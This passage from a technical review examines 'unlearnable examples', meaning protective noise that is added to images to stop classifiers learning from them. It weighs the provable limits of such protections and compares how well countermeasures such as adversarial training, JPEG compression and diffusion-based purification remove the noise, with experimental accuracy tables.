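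Wang and colleagues also designed perturbations to lower this ceiling. They computed class-wise error-minimising noise while adding random noise to the surrogate's weights, so that the perturbations would work on many nearby models. Computing the perturbations for CIFAR-10 took about 40 hours on a GPU. The table gives the certified accuracies at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| σ | Distance r | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
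|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 11.10% | 1.21% |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 13.20% | 1.47% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 11.52% | 1.25% |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 13.43% | 1.42% |

All of these are close to the 10% and 1% that guessing would score. They apply to one fixed test set, and extending them to new pictures of the same kind adds about five percentage points if the test set has 5,000 pictures. Wang and colleagues also used the method on text, certifying an accuracy of 61% at r = 1 for a protected set of film-review sentences with two possible labels.

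The new perturbations do not have a clearly lower ceiling than ordinary error-minimising noise. Wang and colleagues add a constant to each rival method's figures so that all surrogates start from the same accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at r = 1, this raises the ceiling for error-minimising noise from 13.39% to 14.33%. The unadjusted figure is almost the same as the 13.43% for the new perturbations.

### Which models the ceiling covers

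The ceiling applies to random draws from normal distributions centred within a distance r of the surrogate, not to every model within that distance, and up to a tenth of the draws may exceed it. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so with σ = 0.8 a typical draw lies about 2,650 away from its centre, and moving the centre by 1 makes little difference. The certified models are essentially copies of the surrogate with a large random change to every weight, so their low accuracy is unsurprising.

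Training selects weights that work, so a trainer's model is not a random draw. Wang and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18s on their protected CIFAR-10 and found that a given weight typically differed by about 0.01 between runs. They argue that the certified set covers such models because the random noise easily spans differences of that size. But over 11 million weights, these differences add up to a distance of about 33, which is too far for the models to count as centres within a distance of 1 and much too close for them to be typical random draws.

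Even a model at a permitted centre can exceed the ceiling, because the ceiling applies only to the noisy models around it. This happened with one of Wang and colleagues' surrogates, which was trained along with ordinary error-minimising noise. Its clean accuracy was 14.68%, higher than the certified accuracy at the smallest distance, which was 10.41% without the added constant.

Fine-tuning gives a more practical test. Wang and colleagues trained a network normally on their protected version of CIFAR-10, then fine-tuned it on a fifth of the clean training images. Its accuracy rose from 11.62% to 72.37%, and most of the gain came within a distance of 1. The same attack on the specially trained surrogate reached only 12.98%. The ceiling therefore seems realistic for models near that surrogate, but not for models near one that an ordinary trainer would produce.

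Trainers can also reach weights outside the certified set without using any clean pictures. Adversarial training on the protected data gave a network an accuracy of 85.03%, as high as the same training on clean data. The certificate does not apply to a network with a different architecture, because its weights are different. In *SoK*, Zhang and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on data protected in this way, and its clean accuracy was about 75%, against 77.57% with unprotected data.

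The public description of the method leaves out these limits. A news release from CSIRO (2025), the Australian science agency where most of the researchers work, announced a "mathematical guarantee" that holds "even against adaptive attacks or retraining attempts". The theorem is valid for the set of models it describes, but it does not support this claim, which the fine-tuning and adversarial training results contradict. The release does mention that the method is still theoretical and that the results come from a controlled laboratory setting. *SoK*, which shares two authors with the original study, warns that certified learnability may be far below the accuracy a trainer can achieve, and that nobody knows how to make training end in the certified set without controlling the training.

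### Raising the error of the best possible classifier

In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, Zhang and colleagues look for a limit that does not depend on the trainer's model. They use the Bayes error, which is the error rate of the best possible classifier. This classifier knows the probability of every class c for each input x and always chooses the most likely one, so its error rate is

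average over x of [ 1 − max over c of p(c | x) ]

Suppose a dataset contains 50 cats and 50 ships, and a classifier can see only whether a picture is dark or bright. The protector makes some of the dark pictures bright and some of the bright ones dark:

| | Dark pictures | Bright pictures | Bayes error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 cats, 5 ships | 10 cats, 45 ships | 15% |
| Perturbed | 30 cats, 20 ships | 20 cats, 30 ships | 40% |

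The best rule for the original pictures labels dark ones as cats and bright ones as ships. It makes 15 mistakes, mislabelling 5 ships and 10 cats. On the perturbed pictures, every rule based on brightness makes at least 40 mistakes.

With real data, the probabilities are unknown and have to be estimated from neighbouring pictures. Zhang and colleagues give each pair of pictures a similarity

s(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2h²)

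where h sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The estimate p̂(c | xᵢ) is the total similarity of xᵢ to the other pictures of class c, divided by its total similarity to all other pictures. For two overlapping bell curves with a Bayes error of 0.1427, this method gave 0.1426. The protector then looks for the perturbed pictures x′ that solve

max over x′ of the average over i of [ 1 − max over c of p̂(c | x′ᵢ) ], subject to ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε

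A program does this by repeating gradient steps and clipping, as the earlier methods do. For photographs, it measures similarity using the features of a ResNet-18, because distances between raw pixels are a poor measure of similarity in content. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, the estimated Bayes error rose from 0.0565 to 0.2453.

The main theorem states that if the steps are small enough, the estimate will not end up lower than it began, even if some pictures must stay unaltered. It does not establish how much the estimate will rise. The proof also has a gap, because it requires a gradient that changes smoothly, and the gradient can jump where two classes are equally likely.

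According to another theorem, the estimate approaches the true Bayes error as the number of pictures n grows. But its error bound contains a term proportional to 1/√(n·hᵈ), where d is the number of features. For 50,000 pictures with 512 features each and h = 0.9, this expression is about two billion, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for image data.

### Does the Bayes error limit every trainer?

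The Bayes error limits a classifier's accuracy only on data from the same distribution. Zhang and colleagues describe their data as "provably harder to learn from, regardless of the training algorithm", but the trainer learns from perturbed pictures and wants accuracy on clean ones. In the example with cats and ships, a trainer who sees only the perturbed pictures would still learn to call dark ones cats and bright ones ships. That rule is right for 85% of the originals, as before, even though the Bayes error of the training data has risen to 40%.

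Conversely, clean accuracy can collapse even when the Bayes error of the released data is close to zero. This happens with error-minimising noise, which gives every released picture an almost perfect clue to its label. A high Bayes error in the training data is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for low clean accuracy.

The true Bayes error of the perturbed photographs probably did not rise much either. People can still recognise a cat after a change of eight brightness levels, so some classifier can label the perturbed pictures nearly as well as the originals. The estimate of 0.2453 applies to classification from the features of one ResNet-18, and a trainer can use a network that computes different features.

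The experiments confirm that accuracy depends on the training algorithm. On fully protected CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 28.12% to 74.5%. The protection may still be useful, since it lowered accuracy even when half of the data was clean, but that result is experimental and does not follow from the theorem.

### The budget needed for a separable pattern

*Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, by Zhu and colleagues, contains the theorem on random sign patterns. Its results concern how large a perturbation must be to make a dataset linearly separable, not the accuracy a trainer can reach. For the 50,000 pictures of CIFAR-10, its formula guarantees separability only at perturbation budgets of about 73/255 or more. The formula is even less useful for coarse patterns, because it then uses the number of uniform regions instead of the number of pixel values.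 With 16 squares per picture, it cannot guarantee separability at any budget.

Much smaller budgets are enough in practice. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 training pictures that a linear classifier sorted correctly.

| Budget | 16 uniform squares | Error-minimising, sample-wise | Robust error-minimising |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.53% | 46.53% | 46.53% |
| 1/255 | 67.85% | 76.63% | 55.44% |
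| 2/255 | 89.06% | 93.15% | 61.29% |
| 4/255 | 98.32% | 99.87% | 69.03% |
| 8/255 | 99.87% | 99.99% | 78.49% |

Another theorem gives a minimum budget. Let μ₁ be a lower limit on a linear classifier's loss on the clean data and μ₂ an upper limit on its loss on the perturbed data, with a penalty on large weights. If μ₁ is greater than μ₂ and there are C classes, then at least one perturbation must have a size of

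μ₁ / (2μ₂(C − 1))

or more. Zhu and colleagues do not calculate μ₁ and μ₂ for a real dataset. If size means the largest change to any pixel value, the formula requires more than 14 brightness levels for ten classes, whatever the two limits are. But Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that a linear classifier could perfectly fit CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise of only eight levels. The theorem therefore cannot describe that case as it stands.

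### How strong adversarial training has to be

In adversarial training, the trainer shifts every picture at each step in the direction that raises the model's loss, changing each pixel value by at most a. Zhu and colleagues prove that the protector can compensate by using stronger patterns. If sign patterns of size ε make the data linearly separable, patterns of size ε + a keep them separable after any shift the trainer can make, because the shift can at worst cancel the extra strength. Patterns of size 8/255 separate almost all of CIFAR-10, so patterns of size 16/255 should be about enough to keep the data separable under adversarial training with a limit of 8/255.

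A related theorem shows that a budget of four times the trainer's limit is enough if the pictures are large or the limit is high. For CIFAR-10, this condition holds only if the trainer's limit is at least 48 levels, which would require a budget of about 194. For 100 ImageNet classes with pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, the limit must be at least about 8 levels, which would require a budget of about 31.

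Tao and colleagues (2021), whom Zhu and colleagues cite, had already proved that the protection fails if the trainer's limit is at least as large as the protector's budget. The original picture is then one of the shifted versions that the model has to classify correctly, so a model that does well on all of them also does well on the original. The trainer still has to find such a model, and training with a large limit lowers accuracy somewhat. A smaller limit can be enough, since a limit of four levels raised accuracy to about 70% against error-minimising noise of eight levels.

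None of these theorems gives an upper bound on clean accuracy. They show that a linear rule could fit the released images, but a deep network may learn something else, and the usual random crops and flips can break the linear rule. Perturbations also don't need to be linearly separable to reduce accuracy, since autoregressive noise does so without being separable.

### How separability exposes the protection

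A pattern that a simple model can learn is also easy to detect, and Zhu and colleagues used this to design two tests for whether a dataset is protected. In the first, the trainer fits a linear classifier or a small two-layer network to the data. Such models cannot fit ordinary photographs well, so a training accuracy above 70% suggests that the dataset is protected.

The second test uses the noise's resistance to large shifts in brightness. The trainer sets some pictures aside and raises or lowers every pixel value in the rest by half the brightness range, then trains a ResNet-18 on the shifted pictures and tests it on the unshifted ones. An accuracy above 70% again suggests that the pictures are protected. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10.

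| Data | Linear classifier | Two-layer network | ResNet-18, values lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 46.53% | 57.33% | 49.08% |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 99.99% | 99.77% | 97.85% |
| Error-maximising | 82.48% | 97.52% | 99.96% |
| Robust error-minimising | 78.49% | 99.41% | 99.10% |

The linear classifier is the least reliable of the three tests. On CIFAR-100 with error-maximising noise, it fitted only 37.41% of the pictures, below the 70% threshold for detection, so it missed the protection. The two-layer network fitted 83.34%. Across all the protected datasets, the linear classifier missed six, the two-layer network missed one, and the test with lowered pixel values missed one. No clean dataset was wrongly flagged, but the study included only three.

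Both tests judge a whole dataset rather than single pictures. With lowered pixel values, the second test detected all five kinds of noise Zhu and colleagues tried when 60% of the pictures contained it, but only two when 40% did. The noise would therefore be easy to detect if a platform added it to every upload, but would probably go unnoticed if only one person's portraits in a large collection had it.

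## How trainers remove the protection, and how protectors respond

A trainer who suspects that a dataset contains protective noise can change the training so that the model ignores it, or process the pictures beforehand to destroy the noise. Zhang and colleagues write in their review that the protections are often fragile, even under common training methods and data augmentation. Protectors have responded to most countermeasures with more robust noise, but each improvement helps only pictures released after it.

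### Adversarial training

Adversarial training directly counteracts error-minimising noise because it shifts the training inputs to raise the model's loss, which the noise lowers. The network then has to rely on features that survive the shifts, such as shapes.

The shift also destroys faint features that are useful. Meerza, Ozturk and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *DiffUE*, using a ResNet-18 on unprotected pictures. With shifts limited to 4/255, accuracy fell from 95.64% to 86.92% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.32% to 72.19% on CIFAR-100. Training also takes much longer, because each update needs about eleven times the usual computation if the program takes ten steps to find each shift, a common setting.

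Robust error-minimising noise, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2022, prepares for the shift in advance. It adds a third level to the calculation behind error-minimising noise:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of max over ‖s‖∞ ≤ a of L(F(x + δ + s; θ), y) ]

Here s is the trainer's shift, and a is the largest shift the protector prepares for. The noise δ has to keep the surrogate's loss low even after the worst shift within that limit. Stable error-minimising noise, published in 2024, uses random shifts instead, so the protector no longer has to search for the worst one.

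Meerza and colleagues tested both kinds on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and a = 4/255. The table gives the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18.

| Trainer's limit | No noise | Error-minimising | Robust error-minimising | Stable error-minimising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.64% | 11.98% | 31.27% | 25.14% |
| 2/255 | 89.24% | 20.96% | 37.75% | 26.65% |
| 4/255 | 86.92% | 76.95% | 64.64% | 46.85% |

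The toughened noise protects better at 4/255 but is weaker against ordinary training, so a protector has to guess which kind of training to expect. The 20.96% for error-minimising noise is probably too low, because the robust method with a = 0 should produce ordinary error-minimising noise, yet it left an accuracy of 68.54% at that limit in the same study.

Both replies fail against a trainer who uses larger shifts. According to Zhu and colleagues, they work only while the trainer's limit on these shifts is less than half the protector's budget. In *BridgePure*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024) set both the limit and the budget at 8/255 and reached 85.47% accuracy against robust error-minimising noise and 83.86% against the ordinary kind, so the robust version gave no extra protection. This fits Tao and colleagues' theorem that protection fails once the trainer's limit matches the budget.

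Whether 85% accuracy is good enough depends on what the trainer wants the model for. Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested noise that targets the Bayes error. Adversarial training on the protected data reached 74.5% accuracy, 21.5 points below training on the originals, and they consider such a model largely unusable. A company that competes on accuracy might agree, but someone who only wants to recognise most of the faces in a crowd might not.

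### Greyscale and JPEG

Some countermeasures need much less computation because they process the images only once, before training. Liu, Zhao and Larson proposed several in 2023 under the name image shortcut squeezing, including greyscale conversion and JPEG compression.

Greyscale conversion can weaken noise that changes red, green and blue by different amounts. A grey value is roughly 30% red, 59% green and 11% blue, so if the noise raises red and blue by 8 levels and lowers green by 8, the grey value falls by only about 1.4 levels. JPEG compression weakens noise made of fine detail. It divides the picture into squares of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each square as a sum of coarse and fine waves, and rounds the strength of each wave, usually most heavily for the finest ones. This rounding often removes a faint, fine pattern completely.

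Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2023), in *The Devil's Advocate*, tested greyscale conversion and JPEG compression against seven protections for CIFAR-10. Greyscale raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 24.85% to 92.09% against error-minimising noise, close to the 92.89% the network reached when trained on unprotected greyscale pictures. It didn't help against targeted error-maximising noise, where accuracy stayed below 10%. JPEG was more dependable, raising accuracy to between 79% and 85% for six of the seven protections and to 69% for the linearly separable patches. JPEG also lowered accuracy on unprotected pictures to 84.99%, so most of the remaining loss came from the compression rather than from the noise.

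Milder processing usually restored little accuracy in the same study. Gaussian blur left accuracy at 24.08% against error-minimising noise, and reducing the number of brightness levels left it at 25.38%. Mixup was a partial exception, at 51.48%.

Protectors can counter greyscale conversion relatively easily, for instance by changing all three colours in the same way. Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026) note in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* that shortcut squeezing uses so few operations that owners can design noise to withstand them. Some later noise withstands greyscale. In a comparison by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, a ResNet-18 trained on greyscale versions of protected images reached 31.94% accuracy with stable error-minimising noise and 9.66% with self-ensemble noise.

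JPEG compression is a harder problem for protectors, because a fine pattern that changes pixel values by only eight levels has few ways to survive it. In that comparison, JPEG raised the accuracy of models trained on protected data to between 79% and 82% for eleven of twelve earlier protections. The exception was *CUDA*, whose class-wise blur changes the pictures far more than the usual budget allows, and accuracy there was 43.31%.

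Meerza and colleagues found that JPEG compression had a much smaller effect, raising accuracy only to about 45% against error-minimising noise. This is probably because they compressed the pictures more lightly, to imitate online sharing. Ordinary uploading may therefore leave part of the protection in place, even though deliberate, heavy compression removes it.

### Removing patterns that follow a simple rule

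Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used linear separability against the protector. Their method, orthogonal projection, begins by fitting a linear classifier to the protected pictures, which gives a list of weights for each class. It then subtracts from every picture the part that lies along these weights. For a single list w, scaled to length one, the new picture is

x′ = x − (w · x) w

The product w · x′ is zero for every picture, so this weighted sum no longer contains any information about the label. In the earlier example with two classes and a sign pattern, the detector's total of about 96 or −96 would become zero. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values and the projection removes only ten directions, so the picture's content stays almost the same.

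The method works best when every picture in a class carries nearly the same pattern. In tests by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, it restored a ResNet-18's accuracy to about 89% against random class-wise noise, linearly separable patches and the one-pixel shortcut. Accuracy reached only 30.18% against robust error-minimising noise, 29.45% against autoregressive noise and 12.58% against self-ensemble noise, all of which vary from picture to picture and were already available to protectors when the method appeared.

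These results suggest that Perlin noise would survive greyscale conversion if its pattern is the same in all three colours, and that a smooth pattern should lose less to JPEG compression than fine noise does. But if the protector gives each class one fixed pattern, orthogonal projection should remove it. If each class instead has its own grid spacing and each picture its own seed, there is no fixed direction to subtract. Adversarial training would still threaten both schemes at the usual budget.

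Class-wise blur needs a different countermeasure because it adds no pattern to the picture. It amounts to multiplying every picture in a class by the same matrix. COIN, which Li, Wang and colleagues published in 2025, multiplies each picture by a second, random matrix, so pictures of the same class no longer share one blur. In the comparison by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, COIN raised accuracy against *CUDA* from 25.48% to 72.02%, while adversarial training reached 49.32%.

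COIN is less useful as a general tool. It brought accuracy to about 80% against random class-wise noise and the one-pixel shortcut, which depend on exact pixel positions, but it had almost no effect on error-minimising noise, where accuracy was 19.49%. A trainer who doesn't know which protection the pictures carry would have to try several countermeasures and compare the results on a few clean pictures.

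### Keeping the model from settling on the noise

Networks often learn some content before they come to depend on the noise, so a trainer might stop early, but this alone is rarely enough to overcome the protection. Dolatabadi and colleagues measured the highest clean accuracy reached at any point in training. It was 67.13% for targeted error-maximising noise, 38.78% for autoregressive noise, and no more than 32% for the other five protections.

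Staged training tries to prolong the useful period before the network settles on the noise. Dang, Hu and colleagues, who had traced the problem to the early layers, designed a schedule that slows learning in those layers. The approach should work best when there is a useful period to prolong. Ordinary error-minimising noise leaves almost no such period, so it suits a protector who expects staged training.

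UEraser, from 2023, trains a network in two stages on randomly altered pictures. In the first stage, it makes several altered copies of each picture, for example by shuffling the colour channels or changing the brightness unevenly, and trains on the copy with the highest loss. A high loss suggests that the alteration has broken the shortcut, since a network that can still use the noise predicts the label easily. In the second stage, it makes only one altered copy per picture, which is faster.

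Dang, Sura and Xiong trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 in this way for 200 epochs, with the first 50 in the first stage. Accuracy was 91.93% with unprotected pictures and between 83.88% and 90.21% with six protected versions, including 89.36% with autoregressive noise. When they used their own set of learned alterations without the first stage, the network fitted its training pictures well, but its accuracy on clean pictures stayed near 25%.

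Another method replaces UEraser's random choice of alterations with a search. It first trains a surrogate model on the protected data, including the noise, then uses gradients to find combinations of up to 18 standard alterations that raise the surrogate's loss, with a penalty for degrading the image. The resulting alterations worked against the kind of noise used in the search but often failed against other kinds. After a search on error-minimising noise, accuracy was 80.0% against that noise but 22.10% against autoregressive noise. Random choices from the same alterations gave 48.01% against autoregressive noise. UEraser's three simple alterations gave higher accuracy than the learned ones against every protection in the study.

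UEraser looks weaker in the comparison by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, where it reached only 45.83% accuracy against autoregressive noise and 22.79% against self-ensemble noise after 80 epochs of training. Dang, Sura and Xiong reached 89.74% against self-ensemble noise after 200 epochs, so the length of training may explain much of the gap. If so, such noise mainly delays trainers who are willing to train for longer.

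### Rebuilding pictures with a diffusion model

Purification tries to recover something close to the original picture. AVATAR, the method in *The Devil's Advocate*, uses a diffusion model for this. The program first adds random noise z to the protected picture x̃:

x_t = √α_t · x̃ + √(1 − α_t) · z

The value α_t starts near 1 and falls as the number of steps t increases. The diffusion model then removes the noise in t steps. It has learned what natural pictures look like, so it fills in ordinary detail where the protector's pattern used to be.

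For CIFAR-10, Dolatabadi and colleagues chose t = 100 noising steps. With the usual diffusion model settings, the random noise has a typical size of about 40 brightness levels, five times the protector's limit of 8. If there are too few steps, the protective pattern remains, but too many also remove the image's content, and the diffusion model may generate a different object.

At this setting, a ResNet-18 reached between 85.69% and 91.57% accuracy against seven protections. It reached 90.16% on purified pictures that had never been protected, so little of the protective effect remained. Purification changes a picture more than the protector did, but the changes do not reveal the label. Clean pictures that went through the process had an average PSNR of 22.5 dB, lower than the 30.1 dB minimum for noise within 8/255.

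AVATAR was less successful on 100 classes of ImageNet. Accuracy was 80.05% with unprotected data and 72.84% after AVATAR purified data protected by error-minimising noise, but only 39.79% when the noise was the robust version. Larger images may give the protector more room for perturbations, although the diffusion model also matched these classes less closely.

### What the diffusion model has to know

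The main results have a weakness, because the diffusion model for CIFAR-10 was trained on the unprotected CIFAR-10 pictures, and a trainer who has those doesn't need the protected ones. Dolatabadi and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a model trained on small ImageNet pictures. Accuracy fell by at most three points, to between 82.97% and 90.61%. Even a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 pictures with error-maximising noise helped somewhat, with accuracies from 35% to 76%. The trainer needs a good general image model, which anyone can download, rather than clean copies of the protected pictures.

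They also repeated the face-recognition test in which 50 people in WebFace protect their photographs with noise of up to 16/255. Purification with a diffusion model trained on celebrity portraits restored recognition of the protected people for three of four kinds of noise. The exception was the linearly separable patches, which left a visible pattern on the portraits. A company that had copied the woman's protected portrait could use the same approach without an unprotected picture of her.

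A larger budget makes purification harder. Dolatabadi and colleagues protected four CIFAR-10 classes with budgets from 4 to 32 brightness levels, and AVATAR recovered less accuracy as the budget rose. But the noise became extremely visible at the largest budgets, which makes them unsuitable for pictures that people want to share.

They also conclude from a theorem that good protection and invisible noise are incompatible. The theorem limits the expected squared difference between the purified picture and the original, provided the amount of random noise lies between two bounds, the lower of which rises with the size of δ. It gives little support to their conclusion for real pictures, because some amount of random noise meets this condition only if the permitted difference is more than 1.4 times the largest squared difference that any two pictures can have. Any output would fall within that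 limit, so the case for the incompatibility rests on the experiments.

The learnable examples method, a purifier from 2023, guides a diffusion model with the protected picture so that the result stays closer to it. The method also fine-tunes the model on additional clean pictures. D-VAE, from 2024, needs no clean data and uses an autoencoder to separate the protective pattern from the content.

### Learning the removal from pairs

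*BridgePure* relies on protection tools being open to everyone. A trainer collects some unprotected pictures similar to the protected ones and runs them through the same tool, without needing to know how it works. The trainer then uses the resulting pairs of clean and protected pictures to teach a diffusion model to start from a protected picture and recover its clean version.

Wang, Lu and colleagues compared BridgePure with other countermeasures on CIFAR-10. The table covers five kinds of noise, each added to every training picture with a budget of 8/255. The second column lists the clean data each countermeasure used.

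| Training data | Clean data used | Error-minimising | Robust error-minimising | Error-maximising, targeted | NTGA | DeepConfuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without protection | – | 94.01% | 94.01% | 94.01% | 94.01% | 94.01% |
| With protection | – | 23.79% | 20.96% | 9.51% | 12.87% | 15.10% |
| Adversarial training, 8/255 | none | 83.86% | 85.47% | 81.82% | 83.39% | 82.56% |
| D-VAE | none | 88.75% | 83.07% | 83.22% | 87.88% | 88.63% |
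| AVATAR | 50,000 pictures | 88.46% | 89.66% | 90.76% | 88.50% | 89.04% |
| Learnable examples | 10,000 pictures | 90.69% | 90.39% | 91.60% | 91.57% | 91.63% |
| BridgePure | 500 pairs | 93.64% | 84.34% | 86.81% | 94.07% | 93.76% |
| BridgePure | 4,000 pairs | 93.87% | 93.50% | 92.91% | 93.93% | 93.81% |

Without any clean data, a trainer restores accuracy to between 82% and 89%. With 500 pairs, or 1% of the dataset, BridgePure restores nearly all the accuracy against three of the five kinds of noise. Robust error-minimising noise and targeted error-maximising noise take more pairs to overcome, but 4,000 are enough to bring the model within about a percentage point of its normal accuracy.

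BridgePure's figures are the best of four settings for each case. A real trainer would need some clean test pictures to find the best setting, so the figures show what a well-equipped trainer could achieve. They are also far higher than training on the clean pictures alone could provide. In the studies mentioned earlier, a ResNet-18 trained on just 5,000 clean pictures reached about 69% to 83% accuracy, so most of the value here comes from the protected data.

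The method also worked on larger pictures and faces. On photographs of 100 people from WebFace, error-minimising noise had cut accuracy from 87.84% to 1.72%, and purification with 500 pairs restored it to 87.80%. A few pairs can be enough for particular classes. When Wang, Lu and colleagues protected CIFAR-100 with linearly separable patches and then purified it using five pairs from each of ten classes, accuracy on those classes was higher than with unprotected data.

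Unlike other purifiers, BridgePure brings the pictures closer to the originals. It also removed the marks of two protection tools for artists.

The woman with the portrait is at risk from pictures she can't control, such as friends' party photographs or pictures she uploaded before she began protecting them. Wang, Lu and colleagues suggest that protection services should check who owns the pictures people submit. That would stop a company from submitting her old photographs, but not its own photographs of similar faces. Giving each user a different secret pattern might work better, provided that a diffusion model trained on pairs made with one pattern learns little about another.

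### DUNE: noise and a colour shift together

Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier noise is fragile because it is all of one kind. Their method, DUNE, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, makes two changes to each picture. The first is fine noise of up to 8/255, different for every picture, which moves the picture's ResNet-18 features towards a wrong class. The wrong class is always the one three places further down the list of classes. The second is a colour shift, one number each for red, green and blue, which is the same for every picture in a class and points to the same wrong class. DUNE calculates both changes by averaging over five versions of the surrogate saved at different stages of its training.

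JPEG compression removes fine noise but hardly affects a uniform colour shift, while greyscale conversion weakens the colour shift but leaves this kind of fine noise in place. The table gives the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for DUNE and three earlier protections. ECLIPSE is another purifier based on a diffusion model.

| Countermeasure | Error-minimising | Stable error-minimising | Class-wise blur | DUNE |
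|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.26% | 15.94% | 25.48% | 13.26% |
| Adversarial training | 69.72% | 32.43% | 49.32% | 24.96% |
| UEraser | 82.08% | 39.29% | 40.78% | 19.55% |
| Orthogonal projection | 64.37% | 15.99% | 28.66% | 12.81% |
| Greyscale | 89.09% | 31.94% | 22.89% | 10.18% |
| JPEG | 78.91% | 81.58% | 43.31% | 28.88% |
| ECLIPSE | 82.07% | 85.82% | 34.18% | 57.49% |
| COIN | 19.49% | 24.22% | 72.02% | 19.21% |

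Wang, Zhang and colleagues rank the protections by average accuracy over all eight rows, including the one without a countermeasure. DUNE has the lowest average, 23.29%, followed by the class-wise blur at 39.58%. The highest accuracy in each column matters more, because a trainer needs only one countermeasure that works. DUNE is also best by this stricter measure, at 57.49%. Further tests gave 26.73% with AVATAR and 39.84% with D-VAE.

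The comparison is not quite fair to the other methods, because DUNE adds its colour shift on top of the 8/255 limit. Three similarity scores limit the shift, but the PSNR penalty begins only below 20 dB, a typical change of about 25 brightness levels. People may mind a slight tint less than grain, but the tint gives a trainer's network a much stronger signal. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues left the colour shift out, JPEG restored accuracy to 80.65%, so DUNE's resistance to JPEG comes mostly from the shift.

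They also designed countermeasures specifically against DUNE. Combining random colour shifts with random pixel noise left all four networks they tried below 30% accuracy. Random colour shifts with adversarial training did somewhat better. The most effective combination normalised each colour channel of each picture, which evens out uniform shifts, and then applied JPEG compression. It raised a ResNet-18's accuracy to 67.97% and a VGG-19's to 65.77%. Simple processing therefore undoes much of DUNE's protection, though it is less effective than against earlier noise, where it restores accuracy to roughly 80%.

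DUNE's advantage nearly vanished in one test on 100 ImageNet classes. UEraser raised accuracy to 49.22% against DUNE and to between 49.80% and 53.40% against four other protections. The designers of a protection have little reason to look hard for ways to break it, so an independent attempt would be more informative. BridgePure would be a good candidate because DUNE's colour shift is the same throughout a class, and a single pair of clean and protected pictures would reveal it almost exactly.

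### DiffUE: changing what the picture shows

DiffUE alters pictures through a diffusion autoencoder, which leaves no separate pattern to remove. The autoencoder describes a picture with 512 numbers for overall appearance and a second code for fine detail. Meerza and colleagues alter the 512 numbers, then rebuild the picture with the autoencoder. They choose the alterations in the same way as error-minimising noise, so that a surrogate model can easily predict the label. The rebuilt pictures differ slightly in lighting or tone, and an optional setting produces deliberate edits such as a smile or darker hair.

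Purifiers turn unnatural pictures into natural ones, and compression discards fine detail. DiffUE's pictures already look natural, so both should have less to remove. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained on DiffUE's pictures was 10.79% accurate on clean pictures. Greyscale raised this to 13.99%, UEraser to 14.19%, adversarial training with a limit of 4/255 to 17.11%, and JPEG to 17.22%. Learnable examples raised it most, to 33.97%, but the same method reached about 90% against error-minimising noise and its two strengthened versions.

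DiffUE's figures are lower than DUNE's for every countermeasure tested on both except greyscale, although the two studies used different training settings. But the DiffUE tests used only standard countermeasures designed for pixel noise, and they left out AVATAR, BridgePure and adversarial training beyond 4/255. No countermeasure was adapted to DiffUE, so its resistance to a trainer who knows how it works is unknown. Such a trainer could pass the protected pictures through the same kind of autoencoder and look for the protective signal among the 512 numbers. If the signal is simple there, a version of orthogonal projection might remove it.

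The size of the change is also uncertain. Meerza and colleagues limit how much the 512 numbers can change and report, from measurements on 2,000 pictures per dataset, that no pixel value changes by more than 4/255. But their average PSNR for ImageNet is 32.9 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of almost 6/255. Even changing every value by the full 4/255 would give a PSNR of 36.1 dB. Their PSNR for ordinary error-minimising noise is also too low for the limit on that noise, so the error may be in the measurement.

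DiffUE has better evidence than most methods that people find its protected pictures acceptable. Meerza and colleagues showed 56 photographers, digital artists and social media creators sets of pictures, each with an original and four protected versions. The participants considered 98.5% of DiffUE's pictures usable, the same share as for the originals. With pixel noise at a budget of 4/255, half the usual one, they considered 61.5% of pictures usable for stable error-minimising noise, 56.5% for ordinary and 19.2% for robust. Noise is easier to notice beside the original than it would be on a social network, but many people who work with pictures would still object to it at this budget.

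## Pretrained models and training without labels

Nearly all the accuracies given so far come from classifiers that started with random parameters and learned from labelled pictures. Many trainers instead download a network that someone else has trained on a large dataset, replace its last layer and fine-tune it on their own pictures. The company that copied the woman's portrait would probably start from a network that already recognises faces.

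Protective noise relies on being easier to learn than the content. A pretrained network already detects features such as fur, wheels and wings, so it only has to connect them to the labels. That may be as easy as learning the noise, in which case the trainer might not need any of the countermeasures from the previous section.

### Existing noise on pretrained networks

In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all layers of ImageNet-pretrained networks on fully protected datasets, using a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18. Game-based noise comes from a generator that acts as the protector in a game against a classifier. Transferable noise and BAIT are explained below.

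| Noise | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-10, pretrained | CIFAR-100, pretrained | SVHN, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.10% | 55.73% | 90.96% |
| Error-minimising | 16.42% | 61.82% | 55.53% | 37.55% |
| Robust error-minimising | 15.18% | 74.46% | 55.22% | 76.45% |
| Linearly separable patches | 13.54% | 54.20% | 36.98% | 38.91% |
| Transferable | 10.67% | 82.72% | 55.20% | 41.15% |
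| Game-based | 13.25% | 23.17% | 54.09% | 39.68% |
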